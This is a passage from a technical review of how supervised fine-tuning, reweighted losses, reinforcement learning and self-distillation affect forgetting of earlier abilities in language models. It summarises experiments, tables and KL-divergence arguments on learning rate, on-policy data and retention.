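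The DFT results also count against the explanation. DFT pushes even less than EAFT on a confident conflict, so it should protect the model at least as well. Instead, two of the three models had lower general scores after DFT than after SFT, and all three learned far less. DFT lowered Qwen3-4B's mathematics score by 4.8 points.

EAFT also eases off more than DFT on tokens the model already gets right. When the training token has a probability of 0.9 and one other token has the rest, EAFT pushes by about 0.011 and DFT by 0.09. Easing off on easy tokens may therefore matter as much as easing off on conflicts.

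### A loss that amplifies its own preferences

In *PriFT*, Wang, Salzmann and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B on 10,000 medical exam questions and tracked its drift, measured as the average KL(original || fine-tuned) per token. Drift rose quickly under DFT and stayed much lower under SFT, even though DFT, unlike SFT, was supposed to help preserve the model's existing predictions.

The cause is a feedback loop. DFT weights each token by the probability the model currently gives it, so every update changes the weights for the next one. Suppose a training token has a probability of 0.01, and updates from other examples, which share the same parameters, lower it to 0.005. SFT's push on the token rises slightly, from 0.99 to 0.995, but DFT's push halves, from about 0.01 to about 0.005, which makes it easier for other updates to lower the probability again. A token that starts out fairly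 likely, however, gets a large weight and soon becomes nearly certain.

Wang, Salzmann and colleagues observed this split on 64 held-out examples. They sorted the answer tokens into five groups by their probability under the original model. DFT raised the typical probability close to 1 in the top groups and lowered it towards 0 in the bottom group. SFT showed the same pattern more weakly.

Wang and colleagues found further evidence for this in their LP-SFT experiments. They took the alternatives that the original model had given at least 5% probability and counted how many fell below 0.1% after fine-tuning on UltraFeedback, a general chat dataset. SFT suppressed between 3.7% and 13.3% of them, depending on the model, while DFT suppressed about 70%.

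This narrowing can occur even when average accuracy improves. Wang, Salzmann and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 100,000 worked solutions and then sampled 16 answers to each test problem. DFT raised average accuracy from 21.0% to 35.9%, but the share of problems with at least one correct answer fell from 64.1% to 53.9%. SFT raised average accuracy only to 23.5%, and also reduced the share of problems with at least one correct answer, to 55.5%.

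Their remedy, PriFT, calculates the weights once, from a frozen copy of the original model. With the same probability weighting as DFT, this raised average accuracy to 39.7% and the share of problems solved at least once to 68.6%. On the medical data, the drift stayed close to that of SFT. The frozen copy has to come from the original model, because weights from a copy already trained on 2,000 examples worked much worse.

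The average size of the weights doesn't explain the difference. PriFT remained ahead of the other methods when Wang, Salzmann and colleagues rescaled the weights to average 1. DFT's average weight is also not much below SFT's weight of 1. In *What Should SFT Learn?*, Gu, Niu and colleagues (2026) measured it at about 0.8 to 0.86 during training.

The evidence for PriFT is mostly about the target subject. The closest thing to a retention test is on code, where Qwen3-4B-Instruct already scored 82.9% on HumanEval+ before training on Python exercises. After training, it scored 60.4% with DFT, 68.3% with SFT and 76.8% with the frozen weights. The methods differed in how much coding ability they preserved, but these scores don't show how training affected the model's knowledge of history or its refusals.

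Putting less pressure on surprising tokens therefore does not always reduce forgetting. At the least, it also matters whether the token weights can change as the model changes.

### Deciding in advance which examples count

FLOW had used fixed weights before PriFT, although it applies them to whole examples. Sanyal and colleagues run the original model over the training set once and give each example the weight

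$$w = e^{-\text{loss}/\text{median loss}}.$$

An example with the median loss gets a weight of 0.37, and one with three times that loss gets 0.05. Their analysis of a linear model suggests that this limits forgetting because learning nearly stalls along one direction in parameter space, which keeps the model from fitting the new task too closely.

They found the largest effect in image recognition. ResNet-18, a small image classifier, started with 69.8% accuracy on ImageNet, its original task. Ordinary fine-tuning on other image sets reduced that to 19.6% and reached 89.1% on the new tasks. FLOW kept ImageNet accuracy at 65.2% and reached 83.9% on the new tasks. Losing 5 points on the new tasks to keep about 46 on ImageNet is a good trade in most settings, but it doesn't show which method forgets less at equal gain. FLOW also beat a method that averages the parameters of the original and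 fine-tuned models, which reached 54.2% on ImageNet and 80.2% on the new tasks.

The effect on a language model was smaller. When Sanyal and colleagues trained Gemma 2 2B on mathematics, FLOW's accuracy on GSM8K was 0.8% lower than SFT's, but it preserved 5.4% more on the earlier tasks. In Diao and colleagues' experiments, FLOW scored 0.8 to 2.6 points above SFT on general tests, and its mathematics scores ranged from 1.1 points below SFT's to 0.3 above. Sanyal and colleagues compute the weights only once, whereas Diao and colleagues describe FLOW as monitoring losses during training. The two groups may therefore have run different methods, so the second result may not independently confirm the first.

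Results for TALR are less consistent. *SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method and reported that it balanced domain gains and general abilities better than FLOW, LoRA, parameter averaging or a penalty on parameter size, though no method removed the trade-off. But Diao and colleagues found that TALR was worse than SFT on both measures for the two Qwen models. It did better only on GLM4-9B, where it preserved slightly more general ability for the same domain gain.

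The choice of learning rate may explain some of this disagreement. Lin and colleagues report that a smaller rate alone prevents much of the decline in general performance while keeping target performance comparable, and they recommend trying that before TALR. In the comparisons between methods, each paper's own method won. TALR beat FLOW in the TALR paper, EAFT beat both in the EAFT paper, and the new methods in the LP-SFT and PriFT papers beat EAFT.

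### Protecting the alternatives

LP-SFT leaves the push on the training token at full strength. To test it, Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B on a mixture of mathematics, code and chat, then averaged nine scores on mathematics, code and MMLU. The original model averaged 66.8. The average fell to 58.6 after SFT, 60.5 after EAFT and 52.3 after DFT, but only to 65.3 after LP-SFT. On a 72-billion-parameter model trained only on chat data, SFT lowered the average from 63.5 to 54.0, while LP-SFT raised it slightly, to 63.8.

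That is impressive preservation, but these averages are weak evidence of learning. Training on the chat data teaches a model to give helpful answers to general requests, which none of the nine scores measures. The original 14-billion-parameter model had a higher average than every fine-tuned version except LP-SFT trained on mathematics, which beat it by 0.05 points.

Llama-3.1-8B is a better test because it scored only 8.6% at the start on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, and had much to gain from worked solutions. In the table, "drop" is the average fall in score on MMLU and two coding tests, with one attempt per problem.

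| Method | Gain on MATH-500 | Drop elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 23.0 | 6.9 |
| EAFT | 20.8 | 6.8 |
| ASFT | 17.7 | 6.7 |
| LP-SFT | 16.8 | 3.2 |
| DFT | 5.3 | 16.7 |

LP-SFT dropped half as much as SFT but gained about six points less, so SFT has the higher gain minus drop. An SFT run that stopped earlier might have matched LP-SFT on both measures. DFT learned the least and forgot by far the most.

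On Qwen3-4B, with the same training data, LP-SFT gained more than SFT (26.1 points against 22.7) and lost less on MMLU (0.4 points against 1.1), although SFT ended about a point higher on code. LP-SFT can thus beat a particular SFT run on both gain and MMLU loss, but it doesn't do so on every model. Wang and colleagues used one learning rate for all methods in each set-up, so they did not compare LP-SFT with the best that SFT can do.

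Their results are also the main outside check on EAFT. EAFT's overall average was below SFT's in eight of the nine combinations of three models and three training sets. They started from base models, whereas Diao and colleagues started from instruction-tuned ones. This difference may be why EAFT helped in one paper and not in the other, but neither group tested that explanation.

### When the new content really is unfamiliar

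The experiments with the best retention results mostly used material close to what the models had already learned. A Qwen model generated Diao and colleagues' mathematics answers, and two of their three student models were also Qwen models. Their medical model scored 72.6% before training on any of the medical data.

Wang, Salzmann and colleagues gave EAFT a harder medical test with LLaMA-2-7B, which scored 31.4% before training. After 100,000 training questions, SFT reached 33.5%, DFT 31.6% and EAFT 31.3%. EAFT learned nothing measurable, so even perfect retention would not have counted in its favor. Other restrained methods did learn. The frozen probability weights reached 38.1%, and ASFT, which adds a KL penalty to the DFT weights, reached 42.4%. The researchers did not measure abilities outside medicine in any of these runs.

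Gu and colleagues try to separate useful surprises from harmful ones by comparing the original model's probability for each token with and without the question in the prompt. They give more weight to tokens that the question makes more likely. Their method beat SFT and DFT at all five learning rates they tested, but they scored only mathematics and code. The method would not give more weight to a company's new refund period of 45 days, because the question does not make an unknown policy more likely.

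For teaching new facts, there is a case for pushing more on surprising words. *Self-Specialized Teachers for Domain Post-Training* (2026) trains a specialist model with extra weight on tokens that are unlikely under the frozen original model, on the grounds that these tokens show what the original lacks. At the strongest setting, the weight is proportional to the original model's loss on the token, so a token with a probability of 0.01 counts about 44 times as much as one with a probability of 0.9.

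## Why does reinforcement learning often forget less than supervised fine-tuning?

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model on its own answers, whereas DFT, EAFT and the other reweighted losses train it on answers that somebody else wrote. In September and October 2025, two research groups reported that a model loses far less of its earlier ability with RL, and both attributed the difference to on-policy data. The experiments mostly support these claims, but the mathematical explanation needs stronger assumptions, which some of the experiments violate.

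### Two comparisons

Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry and tool use. For RL they used GRPO, which weights each sampled answer by its advantage over the others in its group. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and they used no KL penalty, which would have discouraged the model from changing. For SFT they collected worked answers from stronger models, DeepSeek R1 for mathematics and GPT-4o for chemistry, and kept only those that reached the right result, so wrong answers in the data can't explain SFT's effects on those two tasks.

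As accuracy on the new task rose, the average score on six general benchmarks hardly changed under RL but fell under SFT. The difference was largest in mathematics, where even small gains from SFT came with a large drop in that average. In chemistry and tool use, models trained with SFT kept some of their earlier ability at moderate accuracy on the new task but lost it quickly as accuracy neared its highest level. The same pattern appeared in OpenVLA, a 7-billion-parameter model that controls a robot arm. It learned to pick up a can in a simulator, and forgetting was measured by how well it still opened and closed drawers.

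RL's advantage is unlikely to come from a lucky run, since the grid of settings they list has 80 combinations for SFT and only 10 for RL. They also compared how SFT and RL models of similar accuracy represented random Wikipedia paragraphs internally, using a score that is 1 when every paragraph keeps the same neighbours as in the original model. RL scored 0.94 and SFT 0.56, so SFT had changed the model's internal representations as well as the format of its answers.

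Chen and colleagues compared the methods on larger models. Their target tasks were IFEval, MMLU and Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target number. They generated the SFT answers with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and again kept only the correct ones. REINFORCE is an older RL algorithm that, unlike GRPO, doesn't compare answers with each other. Each table cell gives the gain, then the drop, in percentage points.

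| Model and target task | SFT | REINFORCE | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, IFEval | 25.2 / 27.8 | 17.8 / 7.7 | 18.4 / 3.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU | 11.1 / 38.5 | 8.6 / −0.1 | 14.6 / −0.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Countdown | 25.5 / 36.4 | 7.5 / −0.8 | 60.4 / −0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, IFEval | 24.2 / 5.6 | 5.7 / 2.9 | 17.0 / 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU | 9.4 / 14.6 | 6.4 / −0.6 | 8.4 / 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Countdown | 10.4 / 29.2 | 11.9 / −0.1 | 29.2 / −0.3 |

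When Llama was trained on MMLU, SFT gained 11.1 points and lost 38.5 on other tasks, while GRPO gained 14.6 with no average loss on other tasks. The SFT loss depends heavily on the settings, since Joshi and colleagues later found an SFT run for the same model and task that matched GRPO's gain with essentially no forgetting. On IFEval, SFT gained more than GRPO, which may explain some of its larger loss.

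SFT also made Llama worse at conversation. On AlpacaEval, which compares a model's replies with GPT-4's, Llama had a win rate of 41.6% before fine-tuning. After SFT on Countdown its win rate fell to zero, perhaps partly because of a pattern learned from the puzzles. After GRPO on the same puzzles its win rate was 42.0%.

### Which part of RL protects the model?

Unlike SFT, GRPO uses on-policy data, negative weights on wrong answers, an advantage estimate and, in most versions, a KL penalty.

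Shenfeld and colleagues separated the first two differences on the chemistry task by comparing four objectives.

| Source of the answers | Correct answers only | Correct and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| The model in training | 1–0 Reinforce | GRPO |
| A fixed outside set | SFT | SimPO |

1–0 Reinforce gives a correct answer a weight of 1 and a wrong one a weight of 0, which amounts to sampling from the current model and running SFT on the correct answers. SimPO takes a correct and an incorrect answer from outside the model and trains the model to make the correct one more probable than the incorrect one by a margin. SimPO behaved like SFT and 1–0 Reinforce behaved like GRPO, which is the opposite of what we would expect if negative examples protected the model.

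This is good evidence for on-policy data, but it comes from one task and one small model. Besides using wrong answers, SimPO also differs from SFT in that its loss compares answers in pairs. The experiment used SimPO because simply lowering the probability of wrong outside answers made training unstable.

Chen and colleagues tested the other two differences. Removing the KL penalty, which had a weight of 0.05 in their standard GRPO runs, left the balance of gain and drop about the same, except when Llama models learned IFEval. Replacing GRPO with REINFORCE, which has no advantage estimate, mostly reduced the gain and left the drop small.

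That second result is weaker than it appears, because REINFORCE may sometimes have forgotten little because it learned little. It gained only 7.5 points on Countdown with Llama, where GRPO gained 60.4. The most convincing comparison is Qwen on Countdown, where REINFORCE gained slightly more than SFT (11.9 points against 10.4) and had a drop of −0.1 against 29.2. On IFEval, however, REINFORCE both gained less and dropped more than GRPO with either model, so the advantage estimate may help limit forgetting on that task.

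Song Lai and colleagues also found in 2025 that RL forgets less than SFT, but explained it differently. Chen and colleagues describe Lai's explanation as implicit regularisation from a particular advantage estimator, while Shenfeld and colleagues describe it as learning from negative examples. *Denser ≠ Better* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which shares several authors with Lai's paper, gives a third account. It attributes the effect to reward-guided updates and says that neither KL penalties nor written-out reasoning is the main cause.

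These descriptions overlap because the advantage both gives wrong answers negative weight and cancels the update on any prompt where all the sampled answers score the same. 1–0 Reinforce has neither property and still retained earlier abilities about as well as GRPO, which counts against the view that RL needs them to limit forgetting. The IFEval results are consistent with a weaker view, that on-policy data account for most of the retention and the weighting helps.

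### The nearest correct distribution

An example helps show why a model's own answers disturb it less. Suppose that a model answers a question with A, B, C or D, with probabilities of 0.60, 0.30, 0.08 and 0.02, and that B and D are both correct. Training could make the model perfectly accurate by moving it to B every time, D every time, or any mixture of the two. Shenfeld and colleagues prove a lemma that the nearest of these to the original model is the distribution that results from sampling the original model and discarding the wrong answers.

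Let $p$ be the original distribution, $S$ the set of correct answers and $q$ any distribution that gives only correct answers. Then

$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \mathrm{KL}\big(q \,\|\, p(\cdot \mid S)\big) - \ln p(S),$$

where $p(\cdot \mid S)$ is the original distribution restricted to correct answers and rescaled to sum to 1. The last term is the same for every $q$. The first is zero only when $q$ equals $p(\cdot \mid S)$, so that is the minimum.

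In the example, $p(S)$ is 0.32. Restricting and rescaling gives B a probability of 0.9375 and D a probability of 0.0625, which moves the model $-\ln 0.32 = 1.14$ nats, the unit for KL divergence with natural logarithms. An SFT teacher who always wrote D would move it $-\ln 0.02 = 3.91$ nats, while one who always wrote B would move it only 1.20. So SFT moves the model far when the teacher's correct answer is one the model would rarely have chosen.

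The lemma uses KL(new || original), whereas Shenfeld and colleagues measure drift as KL(original || new). At any fixed success rate below 100%, the same distribution minimizes both. It keeps B and D in their original ratio of 15 to 1 and A and C in theirs. At 100%, KL(original || new) is infinite for every distribution in the example, because A and C get no probability.

The accompanying theorem extends this from one round of filtering to a whole RL run. In each round, the model's correct samples form the correct distribution nearest to the current model, and training fits the model to them. Repeating these steps leads to the correct distribution nearest to the starting point, among those the model can represent. The proof assumes rewards of 0 or 1 and a finite set of answers. It also assumes that the family of distributions has a convenient geometric structure, which neural networks generally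 lack, and that each round fits the kept samples almost exactly, with errors that add up to a finite total over all rounds.

Ordinary RL takes small steps instead, and these can lead to a different distribution. If each answer in the example has its own logit, the average policy gradient on that logit is the answer's probability times the difference between its reward and the average reward, which is 0.32. The gradient is $0.30 \times 0.68 = 0.204$ for B and $0.02 \times 0.68 = 0.014$ for D, so the ratio of B's probability to D's rises above its initial 15 to 1. The model eventually loses D, which is also correct, but it still ends up close to the minimum of 1.14 nats from the original, because B alone is 1.20 nats away.

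Shenfeld and colleagues also tested the idea in a small image task, where any label with the same parity as a handwritten digit counts as correct. They calculated the correct label distribution closest to the original model's, and SFT on labels drawn from it forgot less than RL did. In a related test, SFT on answers from an RL-trained model matched RL's balance of learning and forgetting. RL therefore has no special protection against forgetting, and the choice among correct answers can matter more than the algorithm.

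### Old and new behaviour as two bell curves

Chen and colleagues use a toy model to show how RL can forget less than SFT, contrary to the usual intuition. SFT minimises KL(target || model), while RL with a KL penalty minimises KL(model || target). Only the RL objective allows a model to cover one part of the target and miss the rest, which is why people usually expect RL to forget more.

The toy model outputs a single number. A bell curve around −3 represents old behaviour and one around 3.5 represents the new task. The ideal result has 75% of its probability on the old curve and 25% on the new. SFT trains only on samples from the new curve, while RL trains on samples from the model. Training stops once the model's overlap with the new curve has risen by 0.9, and forgetting is the amount of overlap lost with the old curve.

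If the model is a single bell curve that starts over the old behaviour, it can learn the new task only by moving or stretching. SFT then loses 0.64 of the old overlap and RL loses 0.70, so RL forgets more, as the usual intuition predicts. RL forgets less when the model has two curves, one over the old behaviour and a spare one around 0.5. RL moves the spare curve to the new task and leaves the old one almost untouched. SFT stretches the spare curve and then takes probability from the old one, losing 0.12 of the overlap.

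As Chen and colleagues argue, the version with two curves seems closer to reality because a language model can produce many kinds of output. But the result also depends on distance and learning rate. RL also began to forget when the spare curve started 4 to 6 units from the new task instead of 3. SFT forgot at a learning rate of 0.15 and failed to learn the task at 0.01, the rate at which RL succeeded.

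In March 2026, Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, turned this picture into theorems. Their mass-forgetting theorem gives SFT every advantage. The model already has the exact old distribution and the exact new one, and training adjusts only $\beta$, the share of probability on the old. If the two distributions don't overlap and the data are all new, the SFT loss is, up to a constant,

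$$\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{new}} \,\|\, q_\beta) = \ln \frac{1}{1-\beta}.$$

This loss is 1.39 at $\beta = 0.75$, 0.69 at 0.5 and 0.11 at 0.1, and it reaches zero only when none of the old behaviour is left. The formula changes if the old and new distributions overlap, but the loss still rises with $\beta$ for any two distinct distributions. Training changes $\beta$ according to the share of new examples that the model assigns to the old behaviour, minus $\beta$. When the two distributions are far apart, that share is close to zero, so $\beta$ keeps falling.

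The theorem describes the endpoint of unlimited training, not how much a short run forgets. It is also close to a truism, since a model that perfectly fits data without old behaviour has no old behaviour. If a fraction $\lambda$ of the training data is old, the optimal $\beta$ is exactly $\lambda$.

For RL, they prove that the optimum keeps the intended share of old behaviour, and that training barely disturbs an old curve that is already right. The disturbance depends on how often an old output could be mistaken for a new one, which is less than 1% of the time when the curves have equal weights and are six standard deviations apart. However, much of the difference between the RL and SFT results comes from the choice to include the old behaviour in the target of the RL objective, KL(model || target), but not in the SFT data.

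RL with a KL penalty does have such a target, because the penalty measures divergence from the original model. The derivation doesn't apply without the penalty, yet Shenfeld and colleagues used none, and Chen and colleagues found that removing it usually made little difference. The bell curves therefore describe RL with a penalty that it doesn't need in order to forget less. They also leave out prompts, so old and new behaviour compete for the same probability, whereas a real model can learn to answer chemistry prompts as a chemist and programming prompts as a programmer.

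*Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (Liang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) avoids the first problem. It studies a simple classifier in which several tokens express each of two answers, just as "4" and "four" express the same number. For the same model and prompt, SFT and RL push the choice between the two answers in the same direction. But SFT also trains the model to match the teacher's preference among wordings, whereas RL rewards every correct wording equally.

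That preference can cause mistakes even if the teacher is never wrong. Suppose a model gives "no" a total probability of 0.6, spread evenly over three wordings (0.2 each), and "yes" a total of 0.4, of which 0.3 is on one wording. If the model always outputs its most probable wording, it will answer "yes". Liang and colleagues prove that SFT can cause such errors on an old task the model had mastered, for a limited stretch of training, while RL causes none. Their proof assumes exact average updates, a teacher whose wording preference is stronger for one answer than for the other, and a model that starts with no preference. Real models start with strong preferences, and the same RL update then favours the wording that is already more likely, as it favoured B over D.

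### Sampling less often

Chen and colleagues found that a model can still forget badly when fine-tuned on its own correct answers. Their Self-SFT method samples the original model once, keeps the correct answers, and runs ordinary SFT on them. The lemma seems to offer this as a shortcut around RL, which takes more compute because the model must keep generating new answers. On MMLU, Llama-3.2-1B dropped 34.6 points after Self-SFT, compared with 28.9 after SFT on the larger model's answers and 0.3 after GRPO. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the drops were 14.0, 11.9 and 0.5.

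This is difficult to reconcile with the nearest-distribution explanation, because Self-SFT draws its data from the distribution the lemma identifies as nearest. A likely reason for the failure is that the data are few and fixed. Chen and colleagues sampled five answers to each prompt and trained on the correct ones for two epochs (passes through the data). SFT keeps raising the probability of each training token until it reaches 1, so a model that repeatedly sees the same answers learns those answers rather than the distribution they came from.

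Fresh samples from the model don't have this effect. A token with a probability of 0.3 appears in 30% of them, where it gets a push of 0.7, and gets a push of −0.3 in the other 70%. These pushes average to zero, so training on unfiltered fresh samples would change the model only through noise. Only removing wrong answers creates a net push, which fades as the model stops making mistakes.

Chen and colleagues found that the training samples need not always come from the latest version of the model. In Iterative-SFT, the current model generates new answers at the start of each epoch, and SFT runs on the correct ones. With two Qwen models on IFEval and MMLU, this method was about as accurate as SFT or better, with little or no forgetting. SFT on answers saved from a GRPO run also came close to GRPO, with slightly smaller gains and slightly more forgetting.

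*Finetuning with Sampling* (2026) describes another method, which keeps the SFT loss unchanged and uses sampling to turn outside answers into ones closer to what the model would write. All these methods work only if the model can already produce something correct. For example, if a model has learned that the refund period is 30 days, sampling from it will not produce a new policy of 45 days.

### Learning from a version of itself that has seen the answer

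Self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT) tries to bring outside information into on-policy training. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) use one model as both student and teacher. The student receives only the question, while the teacher also receives an example answer and an instruction to respond in its own way. The student writes a response, and training moves its next-token probabilities towards the teacher's at each token of that response. The teacher's parameters are a slow running average of the student's.

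The method works only if the teacher uses the example without copying it. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 42% of the tool-use tasks on its own and all of them as the teacher, when it was given an example. The teacher's answers were closer to the original model than those of a model trained with SFT, with a KL(new || original) of 0.68 nats for the teacher and 1.26 for the SFT model.

In chemistry, tool use and medicine, SDFT reached higher accuracy than SFT without a significant loss of earlier ability. It can also teach facts that the model could never have sampled, as long as the example supplies them. After training on questions about natural disasters that happened after its pretraining data ended, the model got 89% of the test questions entirely right with SDFT and 80% with SFT. On indirect questions, such as which countries needed humanitarian aid that year, it scored 98% with SDFT and 80%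 with SFT.

The gap in forgetting is less certain. The researchers chose each baseline's settings using only its score on the new task. When Joshi and colleagues also considered retention in choosing settings, SFT and SDFT were close on chemistry and tool use. SDFT kept an advantage on the bar exam, where it gained 26.7 points and lost 5.4 to forgetting, while SFT gained 23.3 and lost 9.9.

SDFT needs about 2.5 times as much computation as SFT and takes about four times as long. It also needs a model that learns well from examples in its prompt. On chemistry, SDFT did worse than SFT with a 3-billion-parameter model, but four points better with 7 billion parameters and seven points better with 14 billion. The student can pick up phrases such as "Based on the text" even though it isn't given a text. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues also found it hard to use SDFT for large changes in behavior,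 such as teaching a model to write out its reasoning when it hadn't done so before.

### When on-policy data are not enough

In July 2026, Wang, Zhao and colleagues reported that self-distillation can cause more forgetting than RL, even though both use on-policy data. They tested self-distillation policy optimisation (SDPO), a method closely related to SDFT. In SDPO, the teacher is given feedback or a correct solution. They trained a model on mathematics, science, tool use and coding in turn, and compared SDPO with GRPO after each stage.

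SDPO learned faster at first. With a frozen teacher, it raised the mathematics score from 32.7% to 56.4%, while GRPO reached 44.7%. By the end of the sequence, SDPO's mathematics score had dropped back to 34.4%, and its tool-use score was 9.9%, compared with 48.9% for the original model. With a teacher that followed the student quickly, the model collapsed after the third task and scored close to zero. GRPO finished above the original model in every category.

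After a single task, SDPO may have forgotten more partly because it had learned more. That doesn't explain its losses at the end of the sequence, when nearly all of the extra mathematics it had learned was gone too.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues use the lemma to explain why self-distillation can move a model further than necessary. On-policy sampling determines which text the student trains on, but the teacher provides the targets for each next token, and a teacher that has seen one particular solution will favour it. In the four-answer example, a teacher that has seen D may prefer D. A student that fully adopts this preference moves 3.91 nats from the original model, although 1.14 would have been enough for perfect accuracy. They also prove more generally that, at an equal success rate, the teacher's distribution is at least as far from the original as the nearest one, and strictly farther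 whenever the two differ on text that the student would reach.

They did not test SDFT itself, but other work points to the same weakness. *iSDFT* (2026) argues that SDFT treats the teacher as the complete answer at every token, and so favours learning over retention. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan prove that, in the two-curve model, a student that starts close enough to its example-guided teacher ends up keeping the same share of old behaviour as the teacher. The student also picks up the teacher's errors. *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that SDFT forgot slightly less than a replay-based rival but lost 3 to 5 points of overall accuracy. Almost all of that loss came from summaries of long meetings, where the teacher invented details and the student, with no outside reward to correct it, learned to do the same.

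## How much of the difference comes from the learning rate?

Most comparisons between SFT and other methods use the SFT run that scored best on the new task. In November 2026, Joshi and colleagues reported that this choice accounts for most of the forgetting in several published SFT results. When they lowered the learning rate and the batch size, SFT learned about as much with far less forgetting. On-policy methods still had an advantage on some tasks, though a smaller one, and a badly chosen learning rate harmed them less.

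### Two settings and a biased choice

Besides the learning rate, developers choose the batch size, the number of examples whose gradients are averaged before each update. For a given number of passes through the data, a smaller batch means more updates. The tool-use training set has 4,046 examples, so two passes give about 506 updates with batches of 16 and about 126 with batches of 64. A run with a low learning rate needs those extra updates to learn the task.

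Joshi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B at seven learning rates between 0.000005 and 0.0001. The gain in target score rose with the rate up to a point and then levelled off, but forgetting kept increasing. Several rates therefore gave almost the same gain, and some of them caused severe forgetting. A researcher who compares only target scores could choose one of these harmful rates, because the score doesn't measure forgetting.

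A tiny difference in score can decide such a choice. In the pair of tool-use runs that differed by 1.03 points in gain and 9.27 in retention, the higher-scoring run used a learning rate of 0.00005 and a batch size of 64, while the lower-scoring run used 0.00001 and 16. The test has 97 questions, so the difference in gain is one question, averaged over three runs. The higher-scoring run's instruction-following score fell from 73.3% to 40.1%, while the lower-scoring run's ended at 69.9%.

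### Re-running the published failures

Joshi and colleagues also repeated four of the comparisons in which Chen and colleagues had found that SFT forgot much more than GRPO. The "original" column in the table uses the SFT learning rates from Chen and colleagues' released training script, with batches of 128. The "gentler" column uses lower rates and batches of 16 or 32. Each cell gives the gain, then the drop, in percentage points.

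| Model and target task | SFT, original | SFT, gentler | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU | 9.3 / 33.0 | 12.1 / −0.6 | 12.0 / 1.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IFEval | 22.6 / 25.9 | 18.2 / 1.6 | 21.4 / 2.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, MMLU | 4.3 / 24.0 | 6.2 / 2.7 | 8.7 / 0.1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, IFEval | 26.3 / 20.8 | 24.6 / 3.9 | 21.6 / 0.3 |

The average gain is nearly the same in all three columns (15.6, 15.3 and 15.9 points), but the average drop is 25.9 points for the original SFT settings, 1.9 for the gentler ones and 0.9 for GRPO. So in these four cases, changing two settings removed about 24 of the 25 points between SFT's average drop and GRPO's.

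GRPO still has the better gain minus drop in three of the four rows. The table may understate its lead, because the researchers looked for a better SFT setting but ran GRPO with only one. They also left out the Countdown puzzle, because the released SFT answers don't include written-out reasoning. On that puzzle, SFT had forgotten a great deal and learned far less than GRPO.

The same change helped when a model learned two tasks in a row. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues trained a model on chemistry and then on tool use, and with SFT it lost much of its chemistry ability in the second stage. Joshi and colleagues reproduced this pattern, then lowered the learning rate and batch size for the tool-use stage only. The SFT model then learned both tasks and kept its chemistry and general abilities about as well as the model trained with the self-distillation method, SDFT. Joshi and colleagues had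 difficulty reproducing the full extent of the SFT forgetting reported in the SDFT paper, even when they chose settings by gain alone, and they don't know why.

### Why small rates had seemed to fail

Chen and colleagues had considered this objection in their paper. They reported that training with a small learning rate reduced forgetting but couldn't reach the same target accuracy, even with more passes through the data. The two tests differed in at least three ways, which may explain why their results appear to contradict each other directly.

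The earlier test trained the model on its own correct answers (Self-SFT), while the later one used the SFT data from the main comparison, which a larger model had written. A model can already produce its own answers, so it may have less to gain from them at any learning rate. The earlier test also tried only two rates, 0.0001 and 0.00001, while the gentler runs with the 1-billion-parameter Llama used 0.00002. The smaller batches also gave the gentler runs four to eight times as many updates per pass through the data as batches of 128 would have.

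No experiment has separated these differences, but part of the earlier finding holds up. When Joshi and colleagues trained for three passes instead of two at low rates, the model learned slightly more chemistry, but still less than in the runs at higher rates.

The reruns support Lin and colleagues' advice to try a smaller learning rate before trying a new loss function. However, an experiment with invented facts showed that this advice does not work for every kind of new material.

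### Choosing settings for both gain and retention

Joshi and colleagues call gain minus drop the joint utility of a run. Their alternative rule caps the drop, setting a forgetting budget, which suits a developer who can say in advance how much loss is acceptable. They applied both rules to validation questions and reported scores on separate test questions, except for tool use, where 97 questions were too few to divide.

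The comparison of SFT and SDFT on Qwen2.5-7B covered 21 combinations of settings for SFT and 42 for SDFT, which has an extra setting for how quickly the teacher follows the student.

| Task and method | Gain / drop at best joint utility | Best gain with a drop of at most 2 | Best gain with a drop of at most 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry, SFT | 34.6 / 1.4 | 34.6 | 35.6 |
| Chemistry, SDFT | 37.0 / 3.2 | 31.2 | 36.0 |
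| Tool use, SFT | 28.5 / 2.8 | 25.1 | 28.5 |
| Tool use, SDFT | 28.5 / 2.1 | 27.1 | 28.5 |
| Bar exam, SFT | 23.3 / 9.9 | 7.3 | 7.3 |
| Bar exam, SDFT | 26.7 / 5.4 | 8.6 | 18.5 |

The methods differ clearly only on the bar exam, where SFT gained 7.3 points within a budget of 3 and SDFT gained 18.5. Tuning the learning rate and batch size therefore did not bring SFT level with SDFT on every task. At the best joint utility, training on bar exam questions lowered the model's mathematics score by about 19 points with SFT and about 2 with SDFT, although both methods lowered its instruction-following score by about 23 points.

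SDFT was also less sensitive to a poor choice of learning rate. On all three tasks, the drop grew from 2 points to 12 over a wider range of learning rates for SDFT, and beyond 12 its losses were less severe. But the choice of settings still mattered. On the bar exam, choosing SDFT's settings by gain alone added 0.1 points to the gain and 3.1 to the drop. Training with SDFT also takes about 1.9 times as much computation as SFT, by the researchers' estimate.

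*On-Policy Adaptation Mitigates Hyperparameter-Sensitive Forgetting in Vision-Language Models* reports a similar difference in robustness for models that process both images and text. GRPO forgot very little across a range of learning rates and training lengths, whereas forgetting under SFT depended heavily on both. In a separate experiment, the researchers took out the model's image encoder and retrained it. The encoder from the SFT model still did worse than the original, which suggests that SFT had damaged the encoder itself and not just the way the model phrased its answers.

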